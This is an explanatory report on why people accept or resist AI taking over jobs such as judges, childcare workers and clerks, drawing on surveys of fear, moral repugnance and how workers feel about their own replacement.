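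When AI replaces a childcare worker, no worker is left to weigh the AI's advice, and the worker loses a wage. There is also no correct answer for how to comfort a child. A parent may object because of the lost wage or because they think a person should do the work, and neither objection depends on misjudging the AI's accuracy. Someone can therefore reject AI in a job without any algorithm aversion. For example, a judge might rely on software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend and still be appalled at the idea of software passing the sentence.

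Fraud may be an example. People tend to favor AI for detecting it, yet Friis and Riley, on thin evidence, placed fraud examiner among the jobs the public would not hand over to AI. Detecting suspicious payments is only part of an examiner's work, and people may feel differently about AI questioning suspects.

Worry about jobs may still affect how people respond to algorithms in general. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found stronger appreciation of AI in countries with low unemployment. Jackson Lu, a co-author, told MIT that people who fear being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it. This is plausible, but countries with low unemployment also differ from others in many other ways.

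Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation also depends on people having seen the algorithm make mistakes. Most people have never encountered an AI judge or care worker, so few can have turned against one after seeing it make a mistake. Dong and colleagues therefore set algorithm aversion aside in their 20-country survey and tried to explain fear of AI by what people think a job requires.

### Eight traits and a count

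Dong and colleagues propose that people compare the human qualities a job needs with the qualities AI could have, and become more afraid the less the two match. They tested this on the six occupations in their survey, including care workers and journalists.

Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good member of each occupation should be. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how much of each trait AI could have "at its full potential". Finally, they rated their fear of AI in each occupation.

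For each participant and occupation, Dong and colleagues counted the traits on which AI's potential was equal to or higher than the requirement. This gives a match score between 0 and 8. An invented respondent, Marta, might give these answers:

| Trait | AI's potential | Care worker needs | Journalist needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 30 | 95 | 25 |
| Sincere | 45 | 85 | 70 |
| Tolerant | 70 | 90 | 55 |
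| Fair | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Competent | 85 | 85 | 80 |
| Determined | 60 | 65 | 85 |
| Intelligent | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| Imaginative | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| **Match score** | | **3** | **5** |

Marta thinks AI could be competent, intelligent and imaginative enough for care work, which makes three matches. For journalism, she thinks it could also be warm and tolerant enough, which makes five. The model therefore predicts that she will be less afraid of AI journalists than of AI care workers. Her opinion of AI is the same in both cases, but she thinks journalism requires less warmth and tolerance.

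Across the whole sample, each additional match went with about one point less fear on the 100-point scale, so Marta's fear of AI journalists should be only about two points lower.

Counting matches also ignores the size of each shortfall. Marta thinks AI falls 65 points short of the warmth that care work needs and 5 points short of the determination, but each counts as one missing match. The score gives every trait the same weight too, although Marta would surely mind a cold care worker more than an unimaginative one.

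A fear like Marta's may or may not fade as AI improves. She might change her mind if she met an AI that seemed warm, which would make her resistance performance-based. But she was already rating AI at its full potential. If she thinks a machine can produce kind sentences without ever being warm, no improvement in performance would satisfy her, and her resistance would look much like principle. Dong and colleagues did not ask their participants which of these views they held.

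### Better at predicting averages than people

The match score explained only 0.4% of the variation in fear between individual answers, a correlation of about −0.06. The relationship is statistically very secure because the sample is so large, but knowing someone's match score barely helps predict how afraid they are.

Dong and colleagues then averaged the answers for each occupation in each country, which left 120 pairs of averages instead of tens of thousands of individual ratings. Among these averages, the match score explained 40% of the variation. Marta's fear may depend on her temperament, her own job, the news that week and how readily she uses the top of a scale. Averaging across 500 people cancels out much of this, leaving what the country's respondents have in common.

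The 40% figure comes from an exploratory country-level analysis; Dong and colleagues had registered only the individual-level analysis in advance. Part of the 40% reflects differences between occupations that hold across countries. When they allowed each occupation its own baseline level of fear, the share explained by the match score fell to about 15%. The model therefore explains why people fear AI more in some jobs than in others better than it explains why people in one country fear AI doctors more than people in another.

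The demands of the job seem to account for most of its predictive power. On their own, the required traits explained 28.5% of the variation between averages, while AI's perceived potential explained less than 0.1%. People in countries where AI's potential is rated highly are not reliably less afraid of it.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether countries differ by more than chance would produce. They built 20 artificial countries by drawing 500 answers at random from the whole sample for each one. Average fear of AI in a given job typically varied by 1 or 2 points between the artificial countries and by about 4 to 6 points between the real ones. Wealth, religiosity, individualism and investment in AI did not significantly predict a country's fear in any of the six occupations, though 20 is a small number of countries for finding such patterns.

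In China, Japan and Turkey, more matches were not associated with less fear. These were also the three least fearful countries, so there may have been less fear for the model to explain. Dong and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions from this, since a few exceptions among 20 countries could easily be due to chance.

The match score's failure to predict fear of AI judges is harder to dismiss. They were the most or second most feared in every country, and fear of them was typically much higher than the score predicts. Something besides the eight traits must contribute to this fear, possibly moral objections to a machine passing judgment.

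Factors that Dong and colleagues did not measure, such as worry about job loss, privacy or discrimination, may be part of the missing explanation. Their descriptions were short and did not specify how AI would share the work with humans, so some participants may have pictured AI replacing people and others may have pictured it assisting them. They also chose occupations likely to be controversial, so their results do little to explain why people accept AI as a file clerk.

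### Medical tasks and human review

A single question about AI doctors also lumps together everything a doctor's office does. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults about eight healthcare tasks. For each task, respondents could accept AI working alone, accept it if a human did a final review, or reject any role for it.

Pasquini reports that 78% of Americans were open to AI translating for patients, including 52% who wanted a human to do the final review and 26% who would let AI translate alone. Another 12% wanted no AI in translation. Americans were least open to AI deciding health insurance claims, where 46% rejected any role for it and 5% would let it decide alone. About half or more would let AI analyze and explain scans and lab tests with human review, but few wanted it to make diagnoses by itself.

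Even for translation, the task with the most support, two-thirds of the people who accepted AI wanted a human to check it. They accepted assistance much more readily than replacement. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. But a patient who wants human review usually relies on someone else to correct the AI.

A lack of warmth or sincerity doesn't easily explain the result for insurance claims, since few people expect either from a claims department. The personalization framework fits better, because claims depend on individual circumstances. People may also suspect that an insurer would use AI to refuse more claims, which would be distrust of the company more than of the algorithm. Pew's questions can't separate these reasons.

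Americans are divided on whether AI would make patients healthier. In the same survey, 37% expected the use of AI for things like diagnosis and treatment to improve patients' health, 36% expected it to make their health worse, and 26% expected little difference. They were much more pessimistic about the relationship between patients and doctors. Pasquini also reports that 47% expected AI to make it worse and 10% expected AI to improve it. Many people who expect no harm to patients' health must therefore still expect AI to harm patients' relationships with their doctors. When Pew asked about their own care, 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used for things like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable.

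Richer and better-educated Americans were more open to AI in all eight tasks. For prescription refills, 86% of upper-income adults accepted a role for AI, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, however, found more aversion in countries where more people had higher education. Both findings can be true, because a pattern in national averages may not hold among people within a country, as Dong and colleagues' results also show.

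Age differences in views of AI in health care have reversed since 2022. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to make patients' health worse rose from 29% to 45%, while the share of those 65 and over who expect it to improve health rose 8 points to 42%. Younger adults have generally had more contact with AI, so familiarity alone does not seem to have reassured them.

Patients can insist on human review only if they know AI is involved. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% of adults consider it extremely or very important that healthcare providers tell them when AI is used in their care. They especially want to know when it is used in medical decisions, and are less concerned about office work such as scheduling.

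## Why replacing some workers is judged morally wrong

Doubts about AI's abilities don't explain every refusal to let it take a job. In Dong and colleagues' survey, people feared AI judges more than AI's lack of human traits could explain. Friis and Riley attribute the firmest refusals to moral repugnance, a concept with a longer history in economics.

### Deals that other people want to stop

The concept owes much to Alvin Roth, an economist who shared the 2012 Nobel Prize for his work on designing markets. His *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007) examines transactions that both sides want to make but other people want to prevent. In 1998, for example, 60% of California voters backed a law that stops restaurants from selling horsemeat. Many Californians didn't want anyone to eat horses. The law had nothing to do with food safety, and people could apparently still turn horses into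 pet food.

Roth's main example is the sale of kidneys. A healthy person can live with one kidney, so a sale could bring the seller money and save the buyer's life. A 1984 US law forbids such sales, although governments encourage people to donate organs for free. Roth finds that people object to payment because they worry that a price might turn part of a person into an object, that a large sum might pressure poor people into selling, and that legal sales might lead to worse practices, such as lenders taking kidneys as collateral.

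People may object to only one feature of a transaction. Roth helped design kidney exchanges, in which two patients, each with a willing donor who isn't a match, swap donors. Each patient gets a kidney in return for another kidney, but nobody pays, and transplant doctors have accepted the practice. Human review of AI decisions may similarly remove the feature many people object to, while the AI still does most of the work.

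Roth also warns that repugnance is hard to predict. Many places ban dwarf tossing, in which a large person pays to throw a small one. Yet there is a world championship in wife carrying, a race in which men carry women over obstacles. When some French towns banned dwarf tossing in the 1990s, a man who made his living from it took his case to the UN's Human Rights Committee and argued that "dignity consists in having a job". The committee ruled against him, accepting that France could ban the activity to protect public order, which it took to include human dignity.

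AI in a job can have the same structure. A company wants to sell AI childcare, a parent wants to buy it, and a neighbor thinks the law should stop them. Roth presented Friis and Riley's survey as a case of repugnance in his blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* In a 2026 interview with Thought Economics, he distinguishes repugnant transactions, which have willing customers, from disgusting products, which have none because almost everyone shares the same disgusts. Outsiders often can't tell that a repugnant transaction has taken place unless someone tells them, which fits Friis and Riley's statement about feeling betrayed to discover that AI was doing the work.

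The comparison with organ sales has limits. Unlike organ sellers, workers who lose their jobs to AI never agreed to the deal, so an objector may only be siding with them. Someone who wouldn't discuss their own marriage with an AI therapist may only be expressing a personal preference. Their objection is repugnance in Roth's sense if they would also stop other couples from doing it.

### Moral standing, prestige and pay

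Here, a job has high moral standing if people strongly believe that a human ought to do it. This differs from prestige, the social rank people give an occupation, which sociologists measure by asking the public to rate jobs. In American prestige surveys, judges and clergy rank far above childcare workers, who rank about as low as file clerks. On moral standing, Friis and Riley's respondents put childcare workers next to clergy and file clerks at the opposite end. Pay is no better a guide to an individual job's moral standing, since childcare workers earn low wages.

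People also see moral value in effort, but that can't explain why they would hand over one job to AI and protect another. The psychologist Jared Celniker and colleagues found that people judge those who work harder to be morally better, even when the extra effort produces nothing of value. An AI gets no such credit because it makes no effort. But people are judging the worker's character, so a diligent file clerk deserves as much credit as a diligent priest. Effort may matter more in sport, where spectators come partly to see it.

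### Four reasons and four flawless machines

The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists caregiving, emotional labor, public speaking and spiritual leadership as common features of the protected jobs. These features describe clergy well and judges only in part, and they don't describe athletes. People could have at least four reasons for refusing to let AI take these jobs.

One way to test these reasons is to imagine machines with no faults. The AI priest gives sermons and advice as good as any human's, and the AI judge always applies the law correctly. The machine sprinter runs 100 meters in eight seconds, and the AI file clerk never loses a document. Anyone who still objects can't be worried about performance. The table shows which machines each reason would lead people to reject, and the bottom row shows whether Friis and Riley's respondents found it repugnant to automate each job.

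| Reason for objecting | Priest | Judge | Sprinter | File clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human is part of what people are buying | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Care must come from someone who can care | Yes | No | No | No |
| Power over people needs an accountable person | Hardly | Yes | No | No |
| The worker deserves the job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Americans find it repugnant** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

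Some work is valued partly because a human does it. Spectators pay to watch sprinters, even though a motorcycle is faster over 100 meters, because they want to see what a human body can do. The same may be true of art, for buyers who care who painted a picture, and of part of a priest's work, in churches where only an ordained person can give certain sacraments. But people go to court for a fair and correct ruling, so this reason doesn't explain the objection to AI judges.

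It also doesn't easily explain why a machine sprinter would be *wrong*. A race between machines might be dull, but it harms nobody unless the organizers pretend the runners are human. Athletes may score high on the repugnance scale because some respondents agreed that the job should stay off-limits to machines when they only found the idea absurd or pictured cheating.

The argument about care has a basis in philosophy. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* draws on P. F. Strawson, who contrasted treating people as participants in a relationship with taking a wholly objective attitude toward them. If you see someone only objectively, Strawson wrote, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". You also cannot resent or forgive them, feel grateful to them, or share the kind of love two adults feel for each other. Even if the AI priest said exactly the right words to a widow,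 she might have nobody to thank for them.

Strawson was writing mainly about adults, so applying his argument to childcare takes a further step, perhaps that children learn to love and forgive from people who can do both. Even then, the argument doesn't explain why replacing sprinters or judges is judged wrong. Litigants don't need a judge to love them, and a judge who loved one side could be unfair to the other.

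Judges can take away a person's money, liberty or children. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, 16 survey participants (19%) raised concerns about robots and morality. One wrote that "individuals" who can't be held accountable should not make moral decisions. Even if an AI judge made no errors, the losing side might still want a person who must explain the ruling and can be removed from office. Accountability explains much less about objections to replacing priests and therapists, who can rarely force anyone to do anything. It might also stop being a reason to object to AI judges if a named official had to answer for each ruling.

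The belief that workers deserve their jobs applies to every occupation, since file clerks need their wages as much as priests do. If that belief explained opposition to AI, most Americans would object to an AI file clerk, and they don't seem to. According to the summary in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, Riley attributes resistance to doubts about feasibility, not to ethical objections about devaluing human labor. That may be true of most occupations, but some of Mun and colleagues' participants objected to AI because people would lose their jobs. Sympathy for workers could raise opposition to AI in every occupation, but it wouldn't explain why opposition is so much stronger in some than in others.

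If people object for different reasons, a concession that satisfies some of them may not satisfy others. Someone worried about accountability might accept an AI judge under human supervision, but a supervisor who checks an AI nursery's records would do little to reassure someone who thinks a machine can't care for a child.

### What predicts acceptance

Eriksson and colleagues' study of 100 AI-related actions allows a partial test of these reasons. In a pilot survey of 120 people, Eriksson and colleagues tried out 12 moral considerations and kept the five that best predicted people's judgments. In the main survey, participants ticked whether each action was risky, created a benefit for someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was, from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point. These are some of the results, with the percentage of people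 who ticked each quality:

| Use of AI | Acceptable (1–7) | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Less accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| Robot childcare, including feeding and diapers | 1.89 | 86% | 15% | 11% | 78% | 47% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 26% | 25% | 50% | 67% |
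| Spiritual guidance | 3.03 | 33% | 27% | 12% | 73% | 20% |
| Replacing a worker because AI is more efficient | 3.68 | 35% | 63% | 21% | 40% | 44% |
| Emotional support in a personal crisis | 4.25 | 37% | 62% | 4% | 58% | 20% |
| Taking over tedious roles such as data entry | 5.40 | 23% | 87% | 5% | 9% | 40% |

The average rating for AI emotional support was slightly above neutral, which fits poorly with the argument about care. If comfort had to come from someone who can care, people should reject AI here almost as firmly as they reject it for childcare. But adults choose this support for themselves and can still turn to a friend, while a small child has no say. Opinions about robot childcare may also depend heavily on safety, since 86% of people considered it risky.

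In the two questions about replacing people, participants rated replacing "a human worker" as slightly unacceptable and using AI in tedious roles as clearly acceptable. Sympathy for the worker may explain part of the gap, because only the first question mentions a worker. But that question also leaves out whether the work is tedious, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sympathy.

Eriksson and colleagues used the five qualities to predict the average acceptability of each action. They left out one action at a time, fitted the model to the other 99 and predicted the missing one. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation between actions, while a model with only risk and benefit accounted for 69.6%. So people seem to consider more than whether AI works well and does some good. For the 40 uses of AI by organizations, the fitted equation was:

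acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × less accountable

Each quality enters the equation as a share between 0 and 1. With the shares for criminal sentencing, the equation predicts an acceptability of 1.83, close to the actual 1.85. It can also roughly estimate how people might rate a flawless AI judge. If nobody considered AI sentencing risky, predicted acceptability would rise to 3.3, still below neutral. If everyone also thought it beneficial, the prediction would be 4.2, barely acceptable.

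A separate equation for personal uses gives robot childcare a rating of 2.0, again close to the actual figure. That would rise to 2.9 if people perceived no risk, and to 5.2 if everyone agreed that someone benefits. But perceived benefit can already include a moral judgment, so these figures may not mean that good enough robots would win people over. A parent who believes that children need someone who loves them may deny that a robot nursery benefits anyone, however safe and attentive the robots are.

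These calculations extrapolate from associations, so they are not forecasts. The 91.4% figure probably overstates how well the five qualities explain people's judgments. The same participants ticked the qualities and rated acceptability, so someone who disliked an action could have ticked "unnatural" to express that dislike. To reduce this problem, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the perceptions of people who found an action acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, giving both groups equal weight. The five qualities then explained 46.6% of the variation. The two groups largely agreed on which actions were riskier (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly agreed on which were more beneficial (0.20).

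People found organizations' uses of AI less acceptable when they reduced accountability, but there was no clear effect for personal uses. This fits the idea that accountability matters when an institution has power over someone. But accountability isn't decisive. In the same survey, 55% of people said that AI customer service without human involvement reduces accountability, yet its average acceptability was 5.12. Losing accountability probably matters less when the worst likely outcome is a late refund.

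### Moralized opposition

Eriksson and colleagues show which uses of AI people find acceptable on average. *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, examines how firmly opponents hold their views. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI outright, depending on the application, and most of these opponents said proof of benefit would not change their minds.

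The researchers looked for three signs of moral conviction. Opponents show consequence insensitivity if they would object whatever the risks and benefits, quantity insensitivity if they object to a little of the practice as much as to a lot, and universalism if they consider it wrong everywhere, whatever the local customs. Most opponents showed all three. If 44% of people oppose an application, more than a fifth of the population would therefore be firm opponents, while if 6% oppose it, only a few percent might be.

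In an earlier version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four applications studied: AI art, AI companions and legal AI. This kind of opposition can therefore extend to AI doing the work of a lawyer or an artist, as well as to intimate relationships with machines. But no question was specifically about replacing childcare workers, priests or athletes.

The type of job affects how strongly people object to AI, even if a single general attitude underlies their views of all these applications. That attitude can explain why one person objects more than another does, while the nature of the work explains why both object more to an AI judge than to an AI file clerk.

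People who say that nothing would change their minds about AI may still use it when it helps them. To test this, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues invited participants back 75 and 573 days after the original surveys for a task in which using AI was to their advantage. Participants whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. After gaps that long, they were probably not just trying to stay consistent with their survey answers. Something else, such as little experience with AI, could still explain both the moral objection and the low use.

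### Is repugnance disguised doubt?

People who object to AI in moral terms may really be worried that it will make mistakes. Someone told to imagine a better and cheaper AI childcare worker may not believe in it and may keep picturing one that injures children. They would then reject AI both times they were asked, and agree that the job should be off-limits to machines "no matter how advanced" AI becomes. Friis and Riley would classify that answer as principle-based resistance, although a few years of safe AI childcare might change it.

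Research on autonomous weapons supports this objection. Many people regard a machine's decision to kill as a clear moral wrong, yet *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone people believed the weapons to be compared with human-operated ones. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found similar responses to information about risk in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*

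Strongly worded survey questions can't show whether people oppose a use of AI on principle or because they fear its results. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measured principled opposition by asking people whether they agreed, for example, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms. Someone who fears that a drone will hit a school could agree with every such statement. The paper acknowledges that detecting opposition based on outcomes would require questions that vary performance, legality or harm to civilians.

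Still, doubt about performance can't explain all of the resistance. Only a third of Eriksson and colleagues' participants considered AI spiritual guidance risky, but almost three-quarters considered it unnatural, and on average they rated it below neutral. They found a romantic relationship with a robot as unacceptable as robot childcare (1.89), although only 42% called the relationship risky.

Opponents of AI may also disguise moral reasons as practical ones. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people with moral objections typically defended them in practical terms. Roth quotes a group of writers who favored allowing organ sales and suspected that the usual arguments against them were attempts to justify "deep feelings of repugnance". This fits the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory, summarized in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, that people usually have a quick moral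 reaction first and look for reasons later. In experiments, people often condemn harmless violations of taboos without being able to say what is wrong with them.

When people feel that replacing a worker is wrong before they have arguments for it, the reasons they give are weak evidence of what would change their minds. Someone who complains about an AI's errors may still object after the errors disappear. The feeling can still be reasonable, and people could be right to want human judges even if they struggle to explain why.

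Experiments can hold performance constant instead of relying on the reasons people give. The Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes an experiment in which Allison, Herzog and Sukin varied a military strike's expected civilian casualties, chance of success and type of weapon. The type of weapon affected Americans' judgments even when casualties and chance of success were the same. The experiment wasn't about AI, but it shows that people can object to a method for reasons other than its stated results.

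### How much better would AI have to be?

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) registers an experiment that applies this approach to AI, planned for May 2026 with about 1,500 US adults. The computer assigns each person to one of four groups of about 375. Each group reads about either AI judges or autonomous weapons, and about either a fully autonomous system or one in which a human authorizes or can override each decision. The registration gives no results.

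Participants first choose between the current human system and the AI system with no stated difference in outcomes. The researchers then offer improvements of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and up to 100% for people who keep refusing. They do this separately for performance, equal treatment and cost. In the court version, performance means public safety. Someone might accept AI judges if they made the public 10% safer but refuse them however much money they saved taxpayers. Friis and Riley, who changed quality and cost together, couldn't detect such a difference.

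Chan and Kurtis also plan to measure what people will give up for their views. They have committed $100 to an organization that opposes AI in the relevant field, such as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Participants can leave the donation unchanged and receive a 75-cent bonus, raise or lower it by $50 and receive 50 cents, or double or cancel it and receive no bonus. The researchers then carry out one randomly chosen participant's decision. The sums are small, but giving up 75 cents to double the donation shows more commitment than answering a survey question.

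The design can distinguish people who refuse every improvement from people who would accept AI if the improvement were large enough. Accepting an offer doesn't prove that someone objected only to AI's performance. A person might think it wrong for a machine to sentence people and still accept it if it prevented enough murders, just as someone who dislikes kidney sales might allow them if they saved enough lives. Refusing every offer doesn't prove a moral objection either, because some participants may not believe that an AI judge could double public safety. To help separate these possibilities, Chan and Kurtis also ask about accountability, human dignity and whether the process matters apart from the outcome. If people who refuse every offer also say that the process matters in itself, disbelief is a less likely explanation for their refusal.

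## How workers judge the loss of their own jobs

Friis and Riley's respondents judged other people's jobs. People's preferences can reverse when the job is their own. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that most people would rather see other workers lose their jobs to humans than to robots, but would rather lose their own job to a robot.

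### A robot or another person

Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) describes an experiment in which participants read about a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its employees with either new employees or robots. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to judge this as onlookers and others to imagine losing their own job. Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, reports that 67% of the onlookers preferred human replacements, compared with only 40% of those imagining their own job loss.

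The website Big Think gives figures of 62% and 37% for a study of 300 people. It reports that the same people answered both questions, but Boston University describes separate groups. With two groups of 150, the 25-point gap would be more than four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A follow-up with 251 people measured sadness, anger and frustration instead of preferences and found the same reversal.

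Granulo and colleagues ran 11 studies with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America and found that workers are less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people. People who had recently become unemployed showed the same pattern (Technical University of Munich, *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people*, 2019). According to Big Think, the 296 manufacturing workers they surveyed, a third of whom expected technology to replace them soon, also preferred robots to human replacements.

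These results show which loss hurts more, but not that workers accept automation, since nobody in the scenario could choose to keep the job. Granulo and colleagues attribute the reversal to two feelings with opposite effects. The first is a threat to self-worth. An accountant whose firm replaces her with another accountant has come off worse in a comparison with a peer. People compare themselves less with machines, so losing the job to software threatens their self-worth less. The threat was also smaller when participants imagined a human replacement who relied on technology such as AI.

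The second feeling is fear for one's economic future, which is stronger when the replacement is a machine. An accountant who loses her job to a colleague can look for work at another firm, but if software can do her job, other firms can buy it too. Puntoni told the Rotterdam School of Management (2019) that people realise the difference in ability between themselves and robots may be permanent, which would make their skills obsolete. Boston University reports that the threat to self-worth was consistently stronger than this economic fear, and that it matters more when people think about their own job. Onlookers have no self-worth at stake, and they may also notice that replacing workers with robots reduces the number of jobs, while hiring new people in their place does not.

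Granulo and colleagues published these studies in 2019. Workers have since seen AI write, argue and joke, and may compare themselves with it more than they did with robots. ScienceBlog's *AI Job Losses Trigger Different Spending Than Human Layoffs* summarises a more recent study that links replacement by AI to a sense of powerlessness and replacement by humans to a weaker sense of belonging. If AI now threatens people's sense of control as well as their income, their preference for being replaced by a machine rather than a person may have weakened.

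### Which tasks workers would give up

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about tasks they had done. For each task, workers first rated how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do the task, and how much they enjoyed it. They then rated how much they wanted AI to do it for them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

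The average rating was above 3, the midpoint, for 46.1% of the tasks. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6.2% averaged 2 or less. Workers who rated a task 3 or higher could select several reasons. They wanted to free up time for higher-value work in 69.4% of these cases, and they described the task as repetitive or tedious in 46.6% and stressful in 25.5%. Workers who gave the first reason presumably expect to keep their jobs and want AI to help with them, even when it would do a whole task.

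In arts, design and media, the average rating was above 3 for only 17.1% of tasks. Workers there often welcomed help with scheduling and other routine work, but not with the creative part. One wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added "No content creation", and another said "I would never use AI to like replace artists". A rating of the whole occupation would miss this distinction between tasks.

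Shao and colleagues found that workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a rank correlation of −0.28) and tasks whose automation made them fear for their jobs (−0.22), though both correlations are weak. They also asked AI experts how well current systems could do each task, and these ratings were only weakly correlated with what workers wanted (0.17).

Workers who most strongly associated AI with suffering gave ratings about 0.4 points lower than otherwise similar workers. People with more than ten years in their occupation were somewhat more willing to automate tasks than those with one or two years, perhaps because they felt more secure or had grown tired of the routine. Republicans and Democrats did not differ reliably.

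After Shao and colleagues accounted for such personal differences, the task explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in individual ratings. Tasks also averaged at most about eight ratings each. Two people in the same occupation may easily disagree about the same task, so the 46.1% figure doesn't mean that workers agree on which half of their tasks to automate.

When Shao and colleagues interviewed workers about how they envisioned using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed a fear or another negative feeling. Of these, 45% distrusted AI's accuracy or reliability, 23% feared for their jobs and 16% thought AI lacked human qualities. So only about 6% of all the workers brought up job loss, but the question did not ask about it, and some may have kept quiet for fear of their employers.

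The workers also rated how much human involvement each task would need. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the most common answer was an equal partnership between human and AI. For 47.5% of tasks, workers thought more human involvement was necessary than the experts did. Editors were the only occupation in which the most common answer was that continuous human involvement is essential. These answers date from early 2025, and AI agents can now do far more without help. The survey covered only tasks that can be done on a computer, so it can't show how childcare workers feel about a robot feeding children.

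Some workers like doing the work themselves. In a February 2026 Gallup poll, 46% of those who had AI tools at work but didn't use them said they preferred to keep working the way they do now (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026, *‘I don’t need help’*). Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, uses AI weekly for mundane tasks but makes her own presentation slides, because it took her time to develop the skill.

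### What a job is worth besides pay

Jacobs tried to put a price on what people would lose besides pay. In his model, a worker is indifferent between staying in a job and leaving it for a guaranteed income of T*, where

T* = M + (N_work − N_outside) / α

Here M is the worker's pay, N_work is the value of everything else the job provides, such as purpose, company and status, and N_outside is the value of what the worker would have instead after leaving. Dividing the difference between N_work and N_outside by α, the value of an extra dollar to the worker, converts it into money. A librarian who earns $50,000 a year would need $58,000 a year to leave if the purpose and company she finds at work are worth $8,000 a year more to her than what she would find elsewhere. She would leave for $40,000 if more time with friends and family were worth $10,000 a year more to her than those benefits.

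To estimate T*, the survey offered workers a guaranteed income if they quit, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps of 10 percentage points to 120%. They would keep benefits such as health care and pensions. Slightly more than half would leave for 80% or less, and about three-quarters for their full salary. Most workers therefore valued what they would gain by leaving more than the purpose, companionship and status their current job gave them.

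One in five workers refused even 120%. Refusal was most common among workers who mainly valued purpose (23%) and least common among those who mainly valued pay (14%), and it hardly varied with income. Expecting a raise doesn't seem to explain refusal, since the youngest workers, who have the most raises ahead of them, asked for the least. The refusal rate was 29% in India, where the online sample was unusually urban and educated, and between 16% and 18% in the other three countries.

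After adjusting for income, occupation, age and other differences, Jacobs also found that workers who valued purpose wanted between 1.9 and 5.8 percentage points more of their salary than those who valued pay. The range depends on how he treated the people who refused every offer. On a salary of $60,000, the difference is about $1,100 to $3,500 a year. This average difference is small, so the argument that money can't make up for a lost job depends mostly on the minority who refused every offer.

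People willing to leave their jobs may still want to work. Jacobs asked what people would do if they lost their job and received a basic income. Among workers who valued status most, 55% would look for other paid work or start a business. Most of those who valued purpose would volunteer or care for others. The survey offered people a choice and an income far more generous than most unemployment benefits, but a worker whose employer buys an AI system may get neither.

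A job may lose some of its value to workers even if they keep it. *Replaceable but Employed* presents an economic model in which workers find meaning in producing something useful and in knowing that it depended on them. The second source of meaning weakens once a machine could credibly do the work, even if the firm never buys the machine. The firm may then have to pay more to keep its workers, which makes the machine more attractive. A developer could therefore benefit from demonstrating a machine publicly before selling any.

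Experimental evidence gives some support to the first step. When Nikolova attributed work to AI, participants found the task slightly less meaningful and were 13% less likely to contribute a slogan of their own. Writing a slogan for a survey is very different from having a career, but the result suggests AI can reduce effort by making people feel their contribution matters less.

### Expecting replacement and expecting harm

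Jacobs also asked workers how likely AI was to replace them within ten years. Among white-collar workers, 40% called it at least somewhat likely, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. This fits current AI's strength at desk work. But the figures pool all four countries, and the Indian sample was 84% white-collar and more worried about automation, so part of the gap may reflect differences between countries rather than occupations.

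Jacobs found that workers who expected AI to replace them were less pessimistic than other workers about AI's effect on their country's politics. The table shows how much higher this pessimism was, in standard deviations, for each one-standard-deviation increase in two other beliefs. A negative figure means less pessimism.

| What workers value most in a job | Belief that AI will replace them | Belief that AI will harm jobs in their industry |
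|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | −0.08 | +0.41 |
| Purpose | −0.19 | +0.54 |
| Company of others | −0.22 | +0.51 |
| Status | −0.30 | +0.48 |

The first question asks for a prediction and leaves open whether the worker would mind. The second asks for a judgment, on a scale from very positive to very negative, about the number and quality of jobs. Among people who expected AI to replace them, 44% of those who valued purpose and 54% of those who valued status still expected it to increase the work available in their industry, compared with 23% of those who valued pay. A programmer may expect AI to write all her code and look forward to supervising it, but she has much more reason to see the change as bad if she expects firms to need half as many programmers.

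Enthusiasm for AI may also link the two beliefs in the first column, because someone impressed by AI may expect it both to take over their job and to improve the country. In Denmark and India, workers who used AI on the job were more likely to expect it to replace them but less worried about its effects on society.

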